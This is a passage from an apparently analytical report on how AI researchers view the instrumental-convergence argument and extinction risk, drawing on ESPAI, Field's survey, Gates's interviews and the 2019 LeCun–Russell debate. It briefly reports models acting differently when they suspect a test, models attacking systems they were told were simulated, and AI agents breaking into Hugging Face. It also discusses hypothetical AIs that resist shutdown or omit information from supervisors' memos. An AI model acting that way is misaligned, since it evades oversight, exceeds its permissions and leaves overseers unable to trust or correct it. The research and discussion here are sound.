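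These numbers are invented, but real models do show signs of suspecting that they are being tested. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses how Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for such signs. In 43% of the records from an automated audit, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The rate for three earlier Claude models was 32% to 36%.

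Cheema mainly complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well because it expects to be judged, or it may break rules because it thinks it is playing a game. Gemini's confusion about the maths problems and Claude's attacks on systems it had been told were simulated could both be examples of the second. Test awareness therefore makes some bad results less informative, as well as good ones, though wrongly concluding that a model is safe is the more dangerous mistake.

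Realistic tasks make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested, but don't eliminate the suspicion. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of test awareness in only 11 of their 1,680 records, and the model took the shortcut in one of those 11. They could count only the suspicions that models wrote down.

### Anthropic's assessment of the risk

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. One limitation it listed was that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed. Anthropic had made a similar case for two older models a year earlier. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company considered the risk at that time very low but not negligible.

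The claim about hidden capabilities concerns the models' abilities rather than their goals, so it bears on the fourth link in the argument. It will be harder to defend as models become more capable. The company also acknowledged that its models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, so low risk from one generation of models is only limited evidence about the risk from the next.

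## How likely researchers think extinction is, and how they rank it

Anthropic's report concerns one company's models. The research group AI Impacts has asked thousands of researchers more broadly how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or something about as bad, in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace, who wrote the essay on trading with ants, has led four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

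The newest published answers appear to be from October 2023. Grace wrote in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, that the 2024 results were coming soon. But *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), which put one of the survey's questions to 241 language models, still compared their answers with researchers' answers from 2023.

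### What the survey asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to roughly 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Of these, 2,778 people, about 15%, took part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents, to give people without strong views a reason to answer.

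All respondents were meant to get a question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were to assume that such machines will exist one day and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

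AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions about extinction, chosen at random to find out how much the wording mattered.

| What respondents put a probability on | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
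| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

Respondents gave the second outcome a higher probability than the first, even though it can't be more likely. If people lose control of an AI and it wipes them out, then AI advances have caused their extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain part of the gap. Naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine.

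The medians make the gap look larger than it is. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and many choose 5% or 10%. The median was 5% when 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, and 10% when 51% did, so a difference of four percentage points in the shares was enough to double it.

All three questions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so someone who expects AI to keep people alive but powerless could give the same answer as someone who expects it to use them as raw material. Greenblatt thinks a takeover by misaligned AI would have a 25% chance of killing everyone. A respondent who agreed, and who thought such a takeover was 10% likely, would put the chance of extinction from it at only 2.5%.

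### Changes since 2016

The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in 2023.

The slight fall in 2023 in respondents' estimates of the chance of disaster is surprising because they had become much more impressed with AI. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, and the year by which respondents collectively gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2022 round was much smaller and covered only two conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the newly added venues had similar opinions to the rest.

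In 2019, another team asked a similar question of 524 authors from the two original conferences, whose median estimate for "extremely bad" was 2%. An estimate of a few per cent therefore seems fairly stable across surveys, but the difference between 2% and 5% may not mean much.

Support for safety research rose more clearly. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it a higher priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

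### Two ways to report 5%

Journalists can report the same survey as reassuring or alarming without getting any number wrong. Suppose ten researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 90%. The median is 5%, so one newspaper writes that the typical researcher thinks catastrophe very unlikely. Another writes that four in ten researchers see at least a 10% chance of it. A third uses the mean, which is 14%. If the researcher who answered 90% had not taken part, the mean would have been about 6% and the median would still have been 5%.

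Most researchers think a catastrophe is possible but do not expect one. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Whether a 5% risk is small depends on how bad the outcome would be. An engineer who thought a busy bridge had a 5% chance of collapsing would close it. People who work on AI risk have discussed such numbers for years, but many outsiders first heard them in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after millions of people learned that leading researchers give AI catastrophe a 10% or 20% chance, or sometimes much more. These individual estimates were higher than the survey's median.

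Answers to questions that don't ask for a number can be harder to interpret. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, 36% of 327 respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. One respondent might call a 1% chance plausible, while another might not use the word for anything below 20%.

In the 2023 ESPAI, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about AI's future risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher can hold this view and still give catastrophe a 5% or 10% chance, since they may think that the public worries too much or about the wrong things.

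### Critics of the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections from two researchers, including the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. He liked some of the questions but thought the survey focused on how much people should worry instead of carefully analysing the risks and asking which policies would reduce them. He also pointed out that not every researcher assumes anyone will build machines that can do every possible task.

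The second point matters for the question about high-level machine intelligence. A researcher who gives such machines a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, thinks the overall chance is 5%, but the survey would record 10%. The three questions about extinction, however, ask what future AI advances will cause, without telling respondents to assume anything about high-level machine intelligence. The answers to those questions were at least as high, so Dietterich's objection doesn't explain away the main result.

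Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained of "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. One question specifies loss of control as the cause, but not how people would lose control or why the AI would then destroy them. A respondent who answered 10% may have been thinking of the instrumental-convergence argument, an AI-designed virus, or nothing in particular, so the extinction figures can't show how many researchers accept the argument.

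In a question closer to the instrumental-convergence argument, survey respondents rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. This is not quite a rejection of the argument, because something can be less likely than not and still be a serious danger.

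Other critics suspect that the respondents were unusually worried to begin with. AI Impacts is known for its interest in existential risk, and researchers who share that interest may be more willing to complete its 15-minute survey.

### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, but she thinks there are too few of them to affect the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little. People who have given the subject so little thought are unlikely to have joined a survey to spread alarm about it.

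She also rejects the idea that unworried people gave up partway through. AI Impacts reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. It showed each person only one version of the extinction question, so each version has far fewer answers than the survey has participants. Some readers mistakenly concluded that most respondents had skipped these questions. Even if the least worried 5% had all dropped out, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median would still have been 5%.

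The views of the 85% who never took part are harder to know. AI Impacts looked up public details about many of them and found that women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate. Women who did respond tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but women made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, and those who did respond gave higher estimates of the danger, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the survey's estimates of the danger.

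We can't tell from these checks what the researchers who didn't respond think, and their views could change the median more easily than Grace's reply suggests. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of nonrespondents would have said the same, the share across both groups would be 49.5% (0.15 × 58 + 0.85 × 48), and the median would drop below 5%. A ten-point difference between respondents and nonrespondents is quite possible. Still, about half of all researchers would be giving at least a 5% chance, so this kind of bias could change the median without making the concern disappear.

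Grace's best evidence against bias is that people who have hardly thought about the question give the same median as everyone else, 5%. But this also casts doubt on the estimates, because people may answer 5% to mean only that extinction seems unlikely and they aren't sure. Her *FAQ* discusses the related worry that people who seldom use probabilities may write 5% when they mean something much smaller, such as 0.01%.

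Respondents' forecasts of when AI will arrive show how much such numbers can depend on wording. The survey asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do every job. Although the questions sound nearly the same, respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every job by 2116. On the task question, people asked to name a date for a given probability expected the machines in about 17 years, while people asked to name a probability for a given date expected them in about 34.

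Grace agrees that nobody should treat the extinction figures as reliable forecasts. She thinks they are still useful because they disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. The evidence for this is strong, because even a fairly biased sample could not easily include more than a thousand published AI researchers who give extinction or something like it a chance of 5% or more.

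### What worries researchers most

In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words rather than asking for probabilities. Tech Brew (2025) reported 4,260 respondents, 71% of whom had doctorates. The team contacted people in more than 90 countries, according to its own account, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

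Only about 3% of the AI researchers surveyed named existential threats, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The post gives misinformation, job losses and surveillance as examples of what people mention unprompted. About 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

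This is consistent with ESPAI, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance, because the same person can give both answers. A homeowner might put the chance that her house will ever burn down at 5%, and insure it against fire, but still worry most about damp because it comes back every winter and she can do something about it.

RAI UK answers the question in the title of its account by saying that the survey "suggests not", which overstates the result. The survey shows that extinction is rarely a researcher's greatest worry, but researchers could still be concerned about it.

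ESPAI itself contains good evidence that the two results are compatible. About half of its 2023 respondents also rated how much concern eleven AI-related scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and their ranking was much as one would expect from the UCL result.

| Scenario | Share calling for substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| False information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
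| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers controlling their populations | 73% |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% |

Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven scenarios by how many people chose "extreme concern", and misinformation came first. The scenario closest to this report's subject, in which a powerful AI causes a catastrophe because its goals are not set right, came seventh. A milder scenario, in which powerful AI systems with the wrong goals leave people with less say in decisions, came tenth. The median estimate for the chance of extinction in the same survey was 5%.

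The ranking doesn't show whether respondents thought misinformation was worse than a catastrophe or only much more likely. If they had multiplied each scenario's probability by the harm it would do, a 5% chance of human extinction might have ranked far ahead of everything else. Perhaps they don't weigh their concerns that way, or perhaps they don't fully believe their own 5% estimate. AI Impacts could test the second explanation with its existing data by checking whether the people who gave high probabilities of disaster also rated the catastrophe scenario as an extreme concern.

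Intelligibberish argues that asking for the probability of a particular disaster steers people towards extreme outcomes. This may be true, but an open question can also bias answers, since people tend to name what they have recently read or talked about. Deepfakes were in the news in the summer of 2024, while an AI takeover was still hypothetical. There is also less reason to think the UCL survey represents the whole field. AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey and so is not a neutral judge, notes that the UCL survey had a 4% response rate and that its organisers did not make clear how they chose the population.

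Both surveys are old for this field. The UCL answers predate the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and the newest published ESPAI answers are almost a year older. Neither survey can show what researchers thought after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a more recent study, ranked AI risks in a third way. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. With practical safety measures, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality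 and unemployment, and centralized power.

These figures are for milder outcomes than ESPAI's, though they look much more alarming. The study counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,300 worldwide, and some hurricanes have done more than $100 billion of damage. An expert could expect several such catastrophes by 2030 and still consider human extinction almost impossible.

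### Forecasters and safety specialists

Few AI researchers have practice in forecasting, so a 2022 study, summarized by Grace and colleagues, also included 88 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The study's AI experts gave 3%, specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and 15 specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%.

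People who work full-time on AI safety give much higher numbers. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading people in that field, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment is before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

| Group | Year | Outcome | Median |
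|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Existential-risk specialists in the same study | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI authors in ESPAI | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

Part of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. The 2022 study asked only about extinction, so it excluded outcomes in which AI left people alive but powerless. That alone could explain the difference between the 3% from its AI experts and ESPAI's 5%. The 3% figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%. The difference in wording can hardly explain the whole gap between 0.38% and 25%.

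Self-selection probably explains much of the rest. People who think the danger is negligible have little reason to make a career of studying it or to attend a summit about it, so the high figure is poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. But people who study a subject because it alarms them also tend to know it best, and their reason for studying it doesn't make their opinion wrong.

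The safety leaders also expect powerful AI soon, with a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence. The organizers defined this as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, a lower bar than ESPAI's, which requires machines to beat humans at every task. Someone who expects such systems within seven years sees little time to solve the problems with training, and will naturally give a higher chance of failure than someone who expects them in 2047.

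The superforecasters have the opposite weakness. They earned their records on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. Their skill at forecasting elections and oil prices may carry over to extinction, especially their habit of giving low probabilities to dramatic events. That habit helps when the future resembles the past, but whether it will is a main point of disagreement.

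*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports a higher figure than the 5% median from researchers who answered the same question. The models' estimate is not independent of human opinion, because they learned from human writing that includes a great deal of discussion of these estimates.

### Support for slowing down

Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. Sandle wrote that unease about the pace of development had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

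This is a big apparent change from 2023, but the questions were different. In 2023, ESPAI asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35% chose slower progress, 27% chose the current speed, and 39% chose faster progress. A researcher could want AI in general to improve quickly, for the sake of medicine, and still want companies to pause work on their most powerful models. The speed of progress has also changed, so someone who was happy with the pace in 2023 could want to slow down in 2026 without having changed their mind.

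Support for a slowdown also doesn't show how likely someone thinks extinction is. A researcher might favour a slowdown because of job losses, cyberattacks or the concentration of power in a few companies. Another may think a 2% chance of extinction is enough reason to slow down, and a third who puts the chance at 20% may oppose slowing down because they expect a less careful country to take the lead.

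## Whether researchers know and accept the argument itself

A researcher may agree that gaining resources helps achieve most goals and still put the probability of extinction near zero, because she expects developers to give AI systems good goals. Learning what researchers think of the instrumental-convergence argument requires asking them about it, and few surveys have come close to doing this.

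### How many researchers know the term

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several technical terms, including "instrumental convergence". Field ran the survey during ERA:AI, a fellowship in Cambridge, and emailed it to 1,090 people, about a tenth of whom replied. Most recipients had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 100 were PhD students. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship.

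At least 37% of these experts had heard of instrumental convergence. The figure of 21% in the abstract is wrong because it counts only those who chose the top two of five answers, which ranged from "never heard of it" to "know it well". About 16% more knew a little. The other 63% had either never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and the paper doesn't separate these two groups, so the true share who had heard of it could be much higher than 37%.

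Even by the corrected figures, most of these experts knew almost nothing about the term. Among academics, 70% gave one of the bottom two answers. But AI research is a broad field, and specialists often don't know one another's vocabulary. In the same survey, 43% knew as little about empirical risk minimization, a textbook idea in machine learning (roughly, choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data). Only 33% knew as little about the AI alignment problem.

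Someone can also know an idea without knowing its name. A robotics engineer who has heard Russell's story about the coffee robot has encountered the main part of the argument, even if she doesn't recognize the term "instrumental convergence".

### Goals, drives and off-switches

Field also asked people how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field had a language model pick out the main objections from 42 interviews with AI researchers, then reworded the nine most common to make the statements. The table gives six of them, and its last three columns show average ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

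| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
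| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

All nine averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements. The industry averages are consistent with a group of 14.

The three groups hardly differed on the statement about self-preservation, which is the one closest to instrumental convergence. Safety researchers rated it less than half a point higher than academics did. The gap was more than a point and a half on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and nearly as wide on whether advanced AI is too far away to worry about. If the pattern holds in a larger sample, safety researchers differ from their colleagues less over whether a machine would try to protect itself than over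 whether it would succeed and how soon the question will matter. The larger disagreements are mostly about the first and fourth links in the chain of five.

About half of the respondents agreed that these drives will emerge, but only 37% knew even a little about the term "instrumental convergence". If the same people answered both questions, at least one in seven respondents accepted something like the idea without knowing the term.

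However, the statement only roughly matches Bostrom's thesis. Its wording, that the drives will "spontaneously emerge", sounds more like an instinct than a plan. A researcher who thinks a machine would guard its power supply only because it has a task to finish might disagree with that wording. Another might agree for a reason outside Bostrom's argument, which is that language models imitate people, and people want to live. The statement also leaves out acquiring resources, the part of the thesis most relevant to whether an AI would use people as raw material.

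In the survey, 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks are generally overstated. The first figure is therefore weaker support for the argument than it may seem. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, just as a doctor can think newspapers exaggerate the danger of a new virus and still want virologists to study it.

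### What researchers said in interviews

The 42 interviews that Field used come from a project in which Vael Gates put the argument to AI researchers directly. *Interviews*, the project's website, presents 97 conversations that Gates held in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, and the other five on recommendation. About 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, and 41% had heard of AI alignment.

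Gates described an AI that runs a company and notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. Its human supervisors must approve its decisions and want a one-page memo, so the AI leaves out whatever might make them object. It has no survival instinct, but it can achieve more if nobody stops it. Gates then asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals, and that this is dangerous.

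Of the 91 people who gave some kind of answer, 55 (60%) called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 51 called it invalid at some point, so at least 15 said both. Gates's team counted anyone who ever called the argument valid as accepting it. Counting only those who never called it invalid would have put the share at 44% at most. Gates describes the group as "pretty split", which is the safest reading of these figures.

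The sceptics' two most common reasons were that designers would not give an AI an objective that produces such incentives, and that people or other AI systems would be watching it. Both reasons are compatible with a badly designed, unsupervised machine having an incentive to avoid shutdown. Omohundro had said that the drives he described would be present unless someone counteracted them, and these researchers expected someone to. They accepted, or at least didn't dispute, that avoiding shutdown is useful for most goals, but they doubted that this would lead to harm.

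The question hid this distinction by joining two claims with "and". Someone who thought the incentive was real but easy to manage would probably call the argument invalid, so support for the mild claim that staying on would help with most goals may have been higher than 60%.

Some people instead objected to the priority given to the problem. Gates reports that 17 raised misuse of AI as a greater worry than misaligned AI, and that 11 thought advanced AI less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Another 22% of those interviewed rejected the argument's first step, whatever they thought of the others, because they believed humanity would never build AI of the kind Gates described. Their main reason was that they could not see how current methods would lead to it.

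A conversation has a big advantage over a questionnaire because the interviewer can explain the argument and correct misunderstandings. But some people find it awkward to tell an interviewer that the argument they have just heard is worthless. One person labelled most of the transcripts, and nobody checked all the labels. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT came out, when GPT-3 was the most impressive language model Gates could mention.

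### Russell's argument in the AI Impacts survey

The largest sample comes from ESPAI, the survey behind the 5% figure for extinction. Since 2016 it has shown some respondents a summary by Russell of why very advanced AI might be dangerous. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full text. Russell says the main concern is a machine's ability to make good decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He argues that an AI's utility function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will want to keep existing and to acquire physical and computing resources, because these help it with its task.

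The second claim is instrumental convergence. Russell states it more strongly than Bostrom, applying it to any capable system, whereas Bostrom wrote of many agents and a wide range of goals. The summary ends with the point about omitted variables and the example of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

The survey then asked, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" In 2023, 1,322 people answered. The 2022 figures are from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

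| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Yes, moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Yes, very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |

The share of researchers who thought the problem at least moderately important rose from 70% to 82% and then to 86%, and few now dismiss it outright. But the share who put it among the most important problems in AI fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2023.

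Respondents also judged how hard the problem is and how worthwhile it is to work on now. In both 2022 and 2023, 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, and about one in seven thought it was easier.

Opinions on urgency changed more. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), about a third of respondents thought the problem was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. This share rose to 60% in 2022 and about 70% in 2023. Even in 2023, though, about 30% thought it was more valuable than other problems, and at least as many thought it was less valuable. The typical researcher in 2023 considered it a very important and unusually hard problem that deserved about as much work as any other.

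These answers are the best evidence that AI researchers take the argument's subject seriously. They are weaker evidence that researchers accept the argument, because respondents were asked only whether it points at an important problem. Suppose an engineer built a system that recommends videos and watched it fill people's screens with angry videos because anger gets clicks. She knows that a machine can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted. She would answer "yes, very important", even if she thought it absurd that a machine would seek to stay on or gather resources. She would not have to consider extinction either, because Russell's summary never mentions it.

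The rest of the survey suggests that many respondents were in her position. The median respondent thought it less likely than not that any leading AI system in 2043 would seek power. Some may expect such behaviour after 2043, but the median answer is still hard to reconcile with wide acceptance of Russell's second claim as he stated it.

### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

In Field's survey, people who knew more safety terms tended to be more worried. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research more than from disagreeing with it. If so, a good explanation would change many minds, and the low acceptance figures would be weak evidence of the argument's merits.

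Some researchers' written comments fit this explanation. One person in Field's survey said the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI was that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films. In ESPAI's 2016 round, 74 people described what they thought people worried about AI misunderstood, and five of them mentioned the belief that an AI will go outside its programming. A paperclip maximizer needs no consciousness, and it does exactly what its goal requires. A researcher who rejects only the idea of conscious or disobedient machines has not yet considered the argument that Omohundro and Bostrom made.

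Other comments don't seem to come from unfamiliarity with the argument. One of Field's respondents, who seems to have thought about it, directly challenged its first link, writing that intelligence and autonomy are separate matters and that language models have no objectives of their own. In the 2016 comments, the most common complaints were about people who overestimate how capable AI is or how close it is to matching humans. A researcher who knew the literature on instrumental convergence well could still have made that complaint.

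Field found a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Field concludes that unfamiliarity is strongly linked to low concern, but a correlation of that size means that differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in opinion (0.23²). Among people who knew the term well or fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. If the first group had about 23 people, the difference would have disappeared had three of them answered differently.

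The gap was larger for another term, scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew the term agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it. This gap is harder to attribute to chance, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. People who worry about AI have a reason to read about it, and some apply for fellowships in AI safety.

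The safety researchers in the sample could produce such a gap by themselves. Suppose 100 people take a survey, and 10 of them are safety researchers who all know the term and think the risks are real. Of the other 90, half think the risks are overstated, and 10 know the term. If knowing the term makes no difference to what these 90 believe, five of the 10 who know it think the risks are overstated.

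| | People | Think risks are overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Know the term | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Don't know the term | 80 | 40 (50%) |

People who know the term "instrumental convergence" look only half as sceptical as those who don't, though learning it has changed nobody's mind. Field could test whether safety researchers account for the difference by recalculating the correlations without them.

Field did run one experiment that bears on cause and effect. Halfway through the survey, each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. One came from the 2014 Russell essay that ESPAI uses. Another was a warning about new technologies in general by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and another was a dramatic forecast of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The last, included for comparison, was a magazine article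 about misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing.

This is weak evidence against the idea that a quick explanation would win sceptics over. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each text, and the readings took less than five minutes, which is too little time to become familiar with a body of research. A fairer test would give a random half of a large group of researchers several hours of reading, including the best criticisms, and compare their views with the other half's a few months later.

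The interviews come a little closer to that, though they had no comparison group. Gates wrote to most of the researchers five or six months later. Of those who replied, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new in their work. The question did not cover which way their beliefs had changed.

Gates's results also show that people can accept the arguments without knowing the research. Besides the shutdown argument, Gates asked about the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 55 people who called that claim valid, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. People who had heard of alignment were slightly more likely to accept the claim, and the difference was larger for the shutdown argument.

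ESPAI found a similar pattern in its much larger sample. People who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues caution that people may think about a danger because it already worries them.

All three studies found more concern among people who knew more or had thought more about the subject. Learning the arguments probably explains some of this, since at least a few sceptics are rejecting something that nobody has argued. But none of this evidence shows that unfamiliarity is the main reason for scepticism, and well-read critics also raise the objections Gates heard most often, which concern good design and oversight.

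### Questions nobody asked

None of these surveys asked whether a very capable AI would be likely to seek resources so far that humanity permanently lost control, a claim Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. None asked whether an AI indifferent to people would use them up, trade with them or leave them alone. Specialists' views on such details are also poorly documented. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts about the aims of their work and deliberately avoided the details of particular philosophical arguments.

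All of the existing answers also predate the attack on Hugging Face, which could easily have changed how many researchers agree that people can always turn their AIs off.

A better survey would explain the argument in plain words, without naming it, and ask how likely each step is if the earlier ones hold. The results could look quite different from a single estimate of the chance of extinction. Suppose two researchers answer like this.

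| Link | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a very capable AI that pursues goals | 95% | 95% |
| Its goals give humans little or no weight | 10% | 70% |
| Most goals reward gaining resources and avoiding shutdown | 90% | 90% |
| It gains enough power to act on this | 80% | 10% |
| Sparing humans costs it more than it is worth to it | 70% | 80% |
| All five | 4.8% | 4.8% |

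Researchers A and B would both answer 5% in a survey like ESPAI, and both accept instrumental convergence. A's estimate is low because A expects developers to give the AI decent goals, while B's is low because B expects people to keep it under control. If new experiments convinced both of them that training leaves AI systems indifferent to people 70% of the time, A's estimate would rise to about 34% and B's would stay at 5%.

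## What prominent researchers say for and against it

Few survey answers come with reasons, but some well-known researchers have argued about instrumental convergence in public, and their reasons are easier to check than a percentage.

### The 2019 debate

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the best-known exchange, which took place on Facebook in September 2019. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted an article that he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published in Scientific American. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence does not produce that drive, they wrote, "any more than horns do". In their view, evolution gave humans the wish to survive and dominate, and engineers have no reason to build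 it into machines.

A commenter, Elliot Olds, replied that people who worry about AI do not assume such a drive. An AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because it makes no money when off. Stuart Russell then gave his toy model of the coffee robot.

LeCun did not really dispute that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without an evolved instinct. He wrote that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world, where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them goals without safeguards. He gave five reasons not to worry:

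1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself.
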